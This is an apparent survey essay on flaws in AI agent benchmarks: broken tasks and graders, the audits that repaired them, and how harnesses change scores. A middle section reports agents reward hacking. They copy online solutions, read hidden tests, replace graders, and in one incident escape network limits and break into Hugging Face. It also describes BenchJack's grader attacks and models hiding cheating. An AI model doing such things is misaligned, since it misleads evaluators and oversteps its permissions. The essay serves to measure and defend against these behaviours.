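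The baseline shows that a score on the airline tasks doesn't measure the share of customers' requests an agent can handle, though without it a reader would probably take 35 percent to mean about a third. The silent agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks. If another agent passes 30, or 60 percent, that score could come from either of two agents that would serve customers very differently. One passes the same 19 and only 11 of the 31 tasks that require a change, which is 35 percent of them. The other passes 30 of those 31 but wrongly changes something in all 19 others.

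It is better to print the trivial baseline next to the score and report the two groups of tasks separately than to subtract 38 points from every score, because an agent that acts can fail tasks that the silent agent passes. Terminal-Bench can also reject any task that passes on an untouched machine. τ-bench cannot do so without losing its tests of refusal, so its graders need other evidence that the agent handled the request, such as the check for a transfer in the telecom domain of τ²-bench.

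### The repairs to τ-bench

Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. They estimated that faults limited the achievable score to about 70 percent in the airline domain and 92 percent in retail. Their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, changes answer keys and adds missing details to the customers' instructions. Some of the old keys listed the wrong passengers, included charges for bags that should have been free, or allowed only one of several equally good flights.

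They then tested three models on both versions, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated customer. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

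On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original order could be due to chance, since the models were only a few points apart over 150 trials. But GPT-5 gained 34 points and Qwen only 9, so the faults had hidden a large difference between them. This could be because GPT-5 followed the written policy more strictly where the key contradicted it, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

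Some of the corrections are less convincing than others. Several only remove unnecessary searches or calculations from the key, which cannot change the result when the grader compares final databases. In another case, a customer claims that someone had already approved a cancellation over the phone. The old key had the agent look up the reservation and leave it alone, but the new key requires it to cancel. A company might well prefer the old behaviour, because anyone can claim to have approval. In the newer banking tasks, agents that believed a similar claim about approved disputes made a mistake. Correcting a key sometimes means choosing between two readings of the policy, and the choice changes which agents pass.

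Princeton HAL removed the doubtful tasks instead. According to its *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems with their grading or specification, and a "clean" set keeps the other 26. The best of the 13 agents listed scored 58.8 percent on the full set and 83.1 percent on the clean one, and the average rose from 44 to 62 percent. If both lists contain the same agents, they passed about 25 percent of trials on the flagged tasks. The gap between the best and worst agents grew from 37.5 to 51 points, so the clean set separates agents better. But 26 tasks are few, and the flagged tasks may have been harder, so removing them could make the benchmark easier as well as fairer.

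Sierra included more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench. The fixes remove incorrect expected actions and impossible constraints, clarify instructions and specify what customers should do when their first request fails. Many came from Amazon's audit, and Sierra credits Anthropic with several others.

### The Terminal-Bench 2.1 audit

Within months of the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues built a process to handle them. One agent collects a task's files, old trajectories and users' reports. A second looks for faults and drafts a repair. A third challenges the diagnosis and runs the reference solution. The agents cannot change the benchmark themselves, and a human maintainer has to approve each repair.

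The audit led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks. Eleven of these had already appeared in an earlier audit by the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and 14 were new. A task could have more than one kind of fault:

- In 16 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed.
- In 12, a package, website or other outside resource had changed.
- In 8, the environment caused trouble, mostly because the task had too little memory, disk space or time.

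The categories leave room for judgement. The team's own release note in May counted nine tasks with changed outside resources instead of twelve.

The effect on individual tasks varied enormously. The table shows average success rates over all the agents tested.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | 5.0% | 80.0% | Instruction and tests disagreed |
| `caffe-cifar-10` | 5.0% | 69.2% | Same, and too few resources |
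| `sam-cell-seg` | 0.0% | 53.3% | Instruction and tests disagreed |
| `mteb-retrieve` | 15.0% | 41.7% | Same, and outside changes |
| `overfull-hbox` | 53.3% | 36.7% | Outside changes |

Averaged over the 28 tasks, the success rate rose from about 35 to 48 percent, which adds roughly four points to the full benchmark score. Five tasks accounted for 63 percent of the total change. Agents had often solved these five correctly, but the tests had rejected their solutions. Success rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks, usually by a few points.

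Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, according to Terminal-Bench. The two weakest agents, which both scored below 40 percent, lost points. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and making a hard task solvable adds little to the score of an agent that rarely solves hard tasks.

The ranking hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which for n agents without ties is

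ρ = 1 − 6(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the number of places that agent i moved. The result was 0.958, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, this means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. No agent moved more than three. That is reassuring for a comparison between a weak agent and a strong one. It is less so for the top of a leaderboard, where three places can separate the winner from a model that few people notice.

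The agents that looked for faults were useful but far from reliable. They found 71.4 percent of the tasks that were eventually repaired (about 20 of 28), and 57.1 percent of the tasks they flagged needed repair (about 20 of 35). These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, since the same process helped decide which tasks to repair.

Later versions of a benchmark still need their tasks and tests checked. *Veritas* (2026) used its own environment to run the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench 4.0. On 22 of the 66 tasks, the reference solution failed its own tests, and on ten more the run gave no verdict. The environment may be the cause rather than the tasks, but anyone who runs the benchmark on a similar system would still get scores that are too low. The paper also tested 133 altered versions of working reference solutions, and the official tests accepted 44. A manual review found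 that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, so the tests had wrongly passed the other ten.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks that its builders drew automatically from the history of real software projects. OpenAI considered SWE-bench Verified flawed and contaminated, and had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the top score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then examined SWE-bench Pro the same way it had examined SWE-bench Verified.

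OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews followed. In the first, agents based on Codex investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell real gaps in the instructions from gaps a programmer could fill by reading that code. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and judged it from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis.

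The first review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and the second found 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between them. Some instructions were misleading, and some left out requirements that nobody could guess. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't give, and others were too weak. The reviews differed most on weak tests, a fault that the engineers assigned to 9.4 percent of all tasks and the agents to 4.1 percent.

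The best model scored 80.3 percent even though 30 percent of the tasks were broken, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of these passes. Others may have come from the model guessing a hidden requirement correctly or having seen the solution in training. The share of broken tasks therefore doesn't show how far, or even in which direction, any model's score is wrong.

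The true count could also be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it is better at finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It attributes the faults in such benchmarks to building them from existing software projects, where tests check one particular change and bug discussions are meant for people who can ask each other questions. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for testing models.

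### When faults cancel out in a comparison

People often defend a faulty benchmark by pointing out that every agent faces the same faults. The formula for grading errors shows when this works. If a and b are the same for two agents with real success rates s_1 and s_2, their reported rates differ by

q_1 − q_2 = (1 − a − b)(s_1 − s_2)

The better agent stays ahead as long as a and b add up to less than 1, but its lead shrinks. With a at 20 percent and b at 10 percent, a real lead of ten points looks like seven, and it takes more trials to tell that lead from chance. Impossible tasks also shrink the lead, because no agent can score on that share of the benchmark.

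The faults stop cancelling when a or b depends on the agent. Suppose one agent really succeeds in 70 percent of trials, but the tests reject a fifth of its good solutions because it uses an unexpected method. It scores 56 percent. A weaker agent that succeeds in 60 percent of trials with the expected method scores 60 percent and appears better. Tests that are too strict are especially likely to cause this because agents solve problems in different ways, but weak tests can cause it too. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that wrongly accepted patches made 24 percent of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect.

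Terminal-Bench and the τ-bench airline domain had such different results partly because of the agents being compared. Scores for the 19 agents on Terminal-Bench ranged from below 40 percent to much higher, and errors of a few points rarely reverse such large differences. The three models on the original airline tasks scored within six points of each other. A benchmark that can tell a small open model from a leading one can therefore still be useless for choosing between two leading ones.

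Errors from faulty tasks and faulty grading do not cancel out when someone uses a score by itself. A company that wants an agent to handle at least 80 percent of requests, or a developer that treats a certain score as a safety threshold, needs the absolute score to be right. So does anyone comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark.

### Whether repairs favour strong models

Auditors tend to look for faults in tasks that good agents fail, because such failures are suspicious. This can bias the results even if every repair is correct. Suppose agents A and B are equally capable, but 20 tasks have faulty tests, ten of which reject only A's correct solutions and ten only B's. If the auditors read only A's failures, they will repair only the ten tests that hurt A, and A will then lead B by ten tasks.

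The Terminal-Bench audit gives some reason to consider this. It used leaderboard trials as evidence, and one of its auditing agents, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, gained the most from the repair. That agent ended up more than seven points above the trend for all 19 agents and climbed three places. But Codex with GPT-5.4 was also an auditor and gained less than the trend predicts, so the identity of the auditor doesn't explain the pattern. Opus 4.6 may simply have produced more correct solutions that the old tests rejected, in which case the repair made its score more accurate. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to look for faults without using any model's failures and check whether Opus 4.6 still gained as much.

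The kind of repair also matters. In its earlier audit, Z.ai adapted all 89 environments to Claude Code, for example by installing a program without which it crashed. These changes alone raised the score of Opus 4.5 from 52.4 to 57.9 percent. On five tasks, Z.ai also told the agent that it couldn't view images directly, which suits a text-only model but could hold back one that can view images. Version 2.1 has no changes for particular harnesses. When a test is stricter than its instruction, Z.ai adds the missing requirement to the instruction, which reveals part of the solution, while Buchanan and colleagues more often relax the test so that it accepts any correct solution.

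Auditors can reduce the risk of favouring one model by running reference solutions, which reveal many broken tasks without involving any model's failures. They can also read passing trials as well as failing ones, which is the only way to find most weak tests, and review a random sample of tasks that nobody has complained about. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their process on 34 randomly chosen tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, people checked every task. They confirmed faults in 12 of the 14 tasks that the agents had flagged, and found two faults that the agents had missed: a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. Benchmark maintainers could also record which agent's failure led to each repair, so that readers could leave out the repairs that began with one company's model and see whether that model keeps its rank.

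## Passing a task without the ability it tests

An agent can pass a task without having the ability it tests, even if the task has a clear instruction and a correct answer key. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a trial in which GPT-5 had to solve a hacking puzzle and submit a secret string as proof. The puzzle came from an old competition, and GPT-5 passed by copying the string from a write-up it found on the web. This result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5 could solve the puzzle itself.

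Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), say that when CAISI tests AI models, it counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intention, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. Such solutions make comparisons unfair because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions can score lower than one that doesn't.

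### Where agents find shortcuts

Many shortcuts involve finding a published solution. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks consist of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the current version of each project contains the fix. An agent can find it without internet access if the container includes the project's full version history, which records every change, including those made after the point where the task begins.

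Other answers end up in the container by accident. CAISI discovered that its agents had found a puzzle's secret string in a configuration file. Shao and colleagues found that the agent in one SWE-bench Pro task had read the reference solution and the hidden tests, then submitted the reference solution as its own.

Graders are vulnerable to tampering because they usually have to run the agent's code, which may be able to change the tests, the programs the tests depend on or the report of the results. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) mentions a model that replaced the grader with one that accepted every submission.

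Some shortcuts look like good programming. One benchmark timed an algorithm but used the same inputs for an untimed warm-up and the measured run. In a probe that Shao and colleagues constructed, an agent stored the results during the warm-up, so the measured run only had to look them up. Storing results is a normal way to speed up a program, so only someone who knew how the benchmark timed the code would notice that the score no longer reflected the algorithm's speed.

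### Exposure, use and credit

An answer file within reach doesn't prove that any score is wrong. To connect a flaw with a score, Shao and colleagues look for three steps, which they call Expose, Exploit and Mislead:

1. The benchmark exposed information or control that the agent was supposed to do without.
2. The agent used it.
3. The grader gave credit for the result, so the score overstates the agent's ability.

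An agent that opens a file of hidden answers has not inflated its score if it ignores the answers, or if it copies them and still fails. A score can also mislead when the agent did nothing to exploit a flaw in the benchmark. For example, WildClawBench, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, gave full marks to an empty submission, and τ-bench similarly passed an agent that did nothing.

Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as

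G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In another of their probes, an agent had to work out from data which variables influence which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects, so the order of the variables revealed the direction of influence. A method that used the order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 before, so

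G = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621

and about 97 percent of the score came from the shortcut.

Nobody can observe S_intended in the trial where the agent took the shortcut, so evaluators have to estimate it from other trials, such as a rerun with the shortcut removed or similar trials in which agents didn't use it. The choice of trials can change the estimate. On Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research problems, trials that closely matched the paper behind the problem averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403, a gap of 0.447. If the agents that missed the paper were also less persistent, part of that gap comes from the difference in persistence rather than from copying.

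An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large this uncertainty can be. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or broke task rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted those trials as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting a shortcut as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without the shortcut, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

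### The audit of 2,385 trajectories

Shao and colleagues applied their three-step method to 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. Software first picked out suspicious events, such as an agent opening a private file. A judge model, GPT-5.5, then examined each event and had to cite the exact records that supported its verdict. Finally, the software checked that those records existed and that the grader had given credit.

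The audit found misleading scores in 431 trajectories, or 18 percent, but that average is a poor summary because 331 of the 431 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Misleading scores made up 67.0 percent of its 494 successful trials, mostly because the agent had found the original paper and copied its solution. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, had a similar rate (24 of 36). No other benchmark exceeded 21.7 percent. Five of the audited sets had no misleading scores, though four of those came from the researchers' internal test suite.

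The rates are not comparable across benchmarks because, for five of them, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, Shao and colleagues audited only trajectories that already looked suspicious. Four of the 52 selected Terminal-Bench trajectories (8 percent) had misleading scores, but that rate can't be generalized to all Terminal-Bench trials.

The results also depend on the judge, GPT-5.5. Human labellers found copying in 38 of 53 Frontier Science trajectories. GPT-5.5 flagged 29 of these and wrongly flagged two others, so its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.76. It probably missed some copying in the full audit too. GPT-5.5 had also produced 283 of the 494 Frontier Science trajectories it judged. It flagged 65.0 percent of its own and 69.7 percent of those from Kimi K2.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

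Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to the maximum of 1.00. These cases show that a shortcut can account for most or all of a score, but not how much shortcuts inflate a typical benchmark result.

### BenchJack's attacks on ten benchmarks

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in benchmarks before any agent had exploited them. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and build an attack that scores as highly as possible without solving any task. The attack must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

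BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader executes code or data that the agent controls.
- The agent's output can contain instructions that sway a judge model.
- The grader matches text too loosely.
- The grading rules leave out part of the task.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered.
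- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

Across ten benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine, including Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and WebArena. It scored below 90 percent on the tenth, AgentBench, because the environments there differ so much that one attack doesn't work on all of them. The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to the danger, because most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that each affect one.

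Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack found new ones. After one round, the share of tasks it could pass by cheating had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Repeated rounds reduced that share to below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds. BenchJack could find no more attacks on those two, but a stronger attacker might.

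SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit after the first repair. The version of Terminal-Bench studied ran its tests in the agent's own container, and Wang and colleagues argue that such a design should be replaced rather than patched. Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced it with separate containers for the agent and the tests.

### Shortcuts in reported results

BenchJack shows what a determined attacker can do after studying a benchmark's code. An ordinary agent may never look for the same flaws, so it may have earned its score legitimately even on a benchmark that BenchJack can defeat. Checking whether shortcuts affected a published result requires reading the trajectories or repeating the trials with the shortcuts closed.

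CAISI examined its own records in 2025 and found few successful shortcuts and many more failed attempts at them. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, three of GPT-5's successes and one of o3's relied on solutions from the web. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 used newer versions of the code twice, and o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks with changes that would not have worked as real fixes.

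The problem was far larger in a 2026 study of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models. In Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a judge model reviewed 731 trajectories from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max and classified 63 percent of the successful ones as retrieving the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Scores fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent for Opus 4.8 Max and from 74.7 to 54.0 percent for Cursor's own Composer 2.5, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

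These figures show why how often a model uses a shortcut should be measured separately from how much the shortcut raises its score. If the judge was right, tasks where Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a fix made up about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't access those fixes. The model could apparently have passed about three quarters of those tasks anyway, by solving them or by remembering a solution from training.

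The 14 points are also only an approximate measure of inflation. Blocking the internet removed documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult. OpenAI also judged about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken, some because the tests require details that the instructions omit. A copied fix supplies those details, so some of the lost passes may be on tasks that an agent had little chance of passing without copying. Jain also notes that agents tried more shortcuts when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

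Cursor has a commercial interest in this result, because its Composer model competes with Anthropic's models and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. But Composer lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study, a finding Cursor had little reason to publicize. An independent rerun would still be useful.

The restrictions also changed the order of models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. The table shows five of the configurations that Cursor tested.

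| Model | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer dropped from third to last among these five, and Opus 4.6 rose from last to third. The apparent progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 also shrank from 15 points to 6.

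Jain concludes that newer, more capable models take shortcuts more often, although the gaps for GPT models were generally smaller. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it examined sometimes attempted to cheat on its hacking tests, but it found no clear trend with capability. The two findings are compatible because AISI counted attempts, while Jain measured their effect on the score. A more capable model could succeed at cheating more often without attempting it more often.

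### Terminal-Bench's leaderboard rules

People who submit results can also break the rules. Terminal-Bench calls it *cheating* when a submitter changes the benchmark to an agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, and *reward hacking* when the model itself exploits a loophole, most often by finding a solution online.

The company behind the agent OB-1 changed the time limits in an early submission to Terminal-Bench's leaderboard and said it hadn't known this was forbidden. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1 returned to first place after resubmitting with the correct limits. Terminal-Bench later removed OB-1 for storing encrypted solutions inside the agent, and the company apologised publicly. Another agent, Pilot, had access to the tests because its developers had uploaded them during setup, which they said was an accident.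 ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions in several trials and copied them into its notes, so Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those trials to zero.

Terminal-Bench introduced stricter rules for its version 2.0 leaderboard. Submitters must provide the trajectory of every passing trial, and a judge model checks these for reward hacking. A trial with reward hacking scores zero, and if the submitter cheated, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The rules allow individual scores to be corrected, but they rely on submitters to provide complete records and on a judge that can miss shortcuts.

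### Whether agents should have internet access

Professionals look things up all the time, and an agent that does this well is more useful than one that can't. CAISI found that its agents mostly used the internet to install software packages. In hacking tests, they also consulted documentation and reference sheets. Blocking these uses could underestimate what an agent can do in practice. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that a ban would make no sense for tasks on live websites, because looking things up is part of the ability under test.

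But a page that explains logrotate's `su` option is different from a page that contains the solution to the log-rotation task. On benchmarks of past bugs, an agent with internet access can often look up the fix, which a programmer can't do for a new bug that no one has fixed yet. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about security flaws and reports that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocked internet access at the network level. CAISI cites an experiment by the company Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, reduced models' performance by about 15 percent.

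One solution is to give agents internet access but keep the answers offline. *VEX-Bench* (2026) lets agents search for background information while they judge whether attackers could exploit a flaw in a program's software components. Its answers are not online, and its builders removed the version history. This approach is harder for a benchmark whose answers are already public.

CAISI now runs coding tests offline and gives agents in hacking tests access to packages and approved websites. Agents can still use an approved website to get around the rules. Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI exploited weaknesses in a package service they were allowed to use, escaped the network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for material related to their tasks.

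Evaluators need to state what a benchmark allows. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and noticed the difference only when it read the trajectories.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent in the instruction not to take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that agents were free to ignore. The warning reduced the share of trials with reward hacking only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. The effect ranged from a 24-point reduction for GPT-5.4 to an 8-point increase for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Terminal-Bench's rule against looking for solutions worked better, possibly because it forbids an obvious action, whereas the shortcuts in BAITBENCH are patterns in the data that an agent could mistake for useful information.

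Clear rules still help reviewers know what to look for. CAISI's old rule for one hacking test forbade agents from looking up any further details about the vulnerability, although reading the program's source code seemed reasonable. The new rule allows agents to read the code but forbids them from looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. Rewriting rules this way also reduced false alarms from the models that review CAISI's trajectories.

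Removing the version history and blocking certain websites takes more work, but evaluators can apply the same changes to a whole benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes both measures and warns that they may not close every route to the answer. A broad block also stops the agent from doing legitimate research.

Reviewing trajectories costs money every time someone tests a new agent. Judge models make it affordable, and CAISI found them more reliable when given the intended solution. Asking the agent whether it cheated is much cheaper but unreliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review trajectories for all its published capability results, which slows down its work.

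Rebuilding the grader is a larger job, but evaluators only have to do it once per task. Houlamy and colleagues developed SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers in a trusted program outside the container where the agent's code runs. That program sends test inputs to the container and grades the outputs. Coding agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, for about $3,000 in total, with a median of $10 per task. The total excludes some later corrections, but it is less than the $4,700 for one complete run of Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The old and new graders agreed on 98.7 percent of ordinary attempts. Of 429 attempts to tamper with the grading, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none.

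A protected grader can still apply a poor test. When Houlamy and colleagues gave an attacking agent the grading code but not the expected answers, 42 of its 168 completed attempts passed without solving the task. Weak tests in the original benchmarks explained 33 of these passes. In one case, the test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in a file, so it accepted a file with millions of numbers. To fix such tests, someone has to work out what a correct solution must do. SplitBench also excludes some tasks it can't grade, such as those where the agent has to leave a service running or reach a target speed, which are normal parts of command-line work.

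Writing new tasks is the most expensive remedy, and it may not last. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from version history. After the switch, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. But DeepSWE's tests are also public, and Shao and colleagues found that five of the 111 DeepSWE trajectories they audited had misleading scores.

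## The agent software, computing resources and time limits

Even when no agent takes a shortcut, the same model can get different scores on the same tasks. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 by 88.0 to 83.4 percent. With the harness that Anthropic used, Fable 5 won by 84.3 to about 81 percent. Each score measures a model together with its reasoning setting, its harness, its token and time budget, and the machine it runs on.

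### What the harness decides

Harnesses differ in which tools they offer, how much of the history they keep, what they do when something fails and when they stop. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and describe them in a long preamble that accompanies every step. The preamble is about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.

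A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. When the history grows too long, Claude Code and OpenCode condense it and continue, but mini-SWE-agent stops. With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 mini-SWE-agent trials on hard tasks ended this way. The other two harnesses also failed eight of those 11 tasks, so stopping made less difference than the count suggests.

How a harness handles errors can decide the outcome of a trial. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes two attempts by the model Kimi K3 to move some text in an image, each using a different harness. Both times, Kimi started the image editor GIMP with a script that didn't include a command to quit, so the process hung. In one attempt, the harness openJiuwen stopped the process after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the mistake, saw that GIMP had already written the image,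 checked it and passed. In the other, the harness PI, which by default sets no time limit on commands, left the process running. Kimi received no further output, and the trial ended at the 40-minute deadline.

PI's approach suits a model that sets its own limits, as GPT-6 Astra did on more than half of its commands in PI. A harness can also end a trial too soon. OpenHands ends a trial when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action, which prevents endless loops. This rule ended 55 trials in Li and colleagues' experiments, including 48 in which Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert.

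### The same model in two harnesses

The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists several models both in their developers' own software and in Terminus 2, the project's neutral harness. The scores and their 95 percent margins come from Terminal-Bench. The last column gives the margin of the difference between two scores, which is √(m_1² + m_2²) for independent scores with margins m_1 and m_2.

| Model | Developer's software | Terminus 2 | Difference |
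|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% ± 2.3 (Claude Code) | 80.5% ± 2.3 | +3.3 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.2% ± 2.2 (Codex) | 78.0% ± 2.4 | +5.2 ± 3.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 68.9% ± 2.8 (Claude Code) | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +2.8 ± 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% ± 3.3 (Gemini CLI) | 65.6% ± 3.2 | +0.2 ± 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% ± 2.7 (Gemini CLI) | 73.9% ± 2.5 | −8.1 ± 3.7 |

The gap for Fable 5 is at the edge of what chance could produce, so it is weak evidence that Claude Code is better for this model. The harness may also not be the only difference, since an earlier version of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard listed the 83.8 percent entry with "xhigh" reasoning effort and the 80.4 percent entry with "high". The gaps for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are too large to be due to chance, but they are in opposite directions, so developers' own software evidently isn't always the best choice for their models.

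### Studies that vary model and harness separately

A leaderboard shows only the combinations of model and harness that people submitted. Liu and Han instead ran seven models in all three of their harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, without internet access. They also repeated many runs under the same conditions to see how much scores vary by chance.

Switching harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of the 45 hardest tasks (the median over pairs of runs), and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching to another model changed the outcome of 26 percent. When results were averaged over the seven models, no harness was detectably better than another.

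Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks, enough to rule out large differences between harnesses. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within five points of zero. A single run could still be misleading. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second, which would have been a statistically significant difference on its own.

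Some combinations did differ by more than a rerun would explain. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. OpenCode's lower score with Qwen probably has to do with a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode ends the trial. OpenCode ended 34 Qwen trials this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the number of passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the improvement could still be due to chance.

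Li and colleagues found larger effects on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38, so the ranking reversed. They counted one run per task and didn't measure how much results vary between runs. With 63 tasks, chance could easily account for GPT's gain of seven, but could hardly account for Claude's loss of 17.

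The tasks may explain why the two studies differ. A trial on Terminal-Bench 4.0 can last for hours, which gives a command more chances to hang. The studies also used mostly different harnesses, and Li and colleagues left more of their settings unequal. Like Li and colleagues, *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports a large effect, an 18-point gap between two harnesses with MiniMax on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The best harness again depended on the model.

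The model usually matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits scores from many benchmarks with the equation

score = baseline + model effect + harness effect + benchmark effect + error

The best and worst models differed by 45.1 points, and the best and worst harnesses by 8.7. But this equation gives each harness a single effect that is the same for every model. When a harness helps GPT and hurts Claude, those effects partly cancel out, and the harness looks less important than it can be for a particular model.

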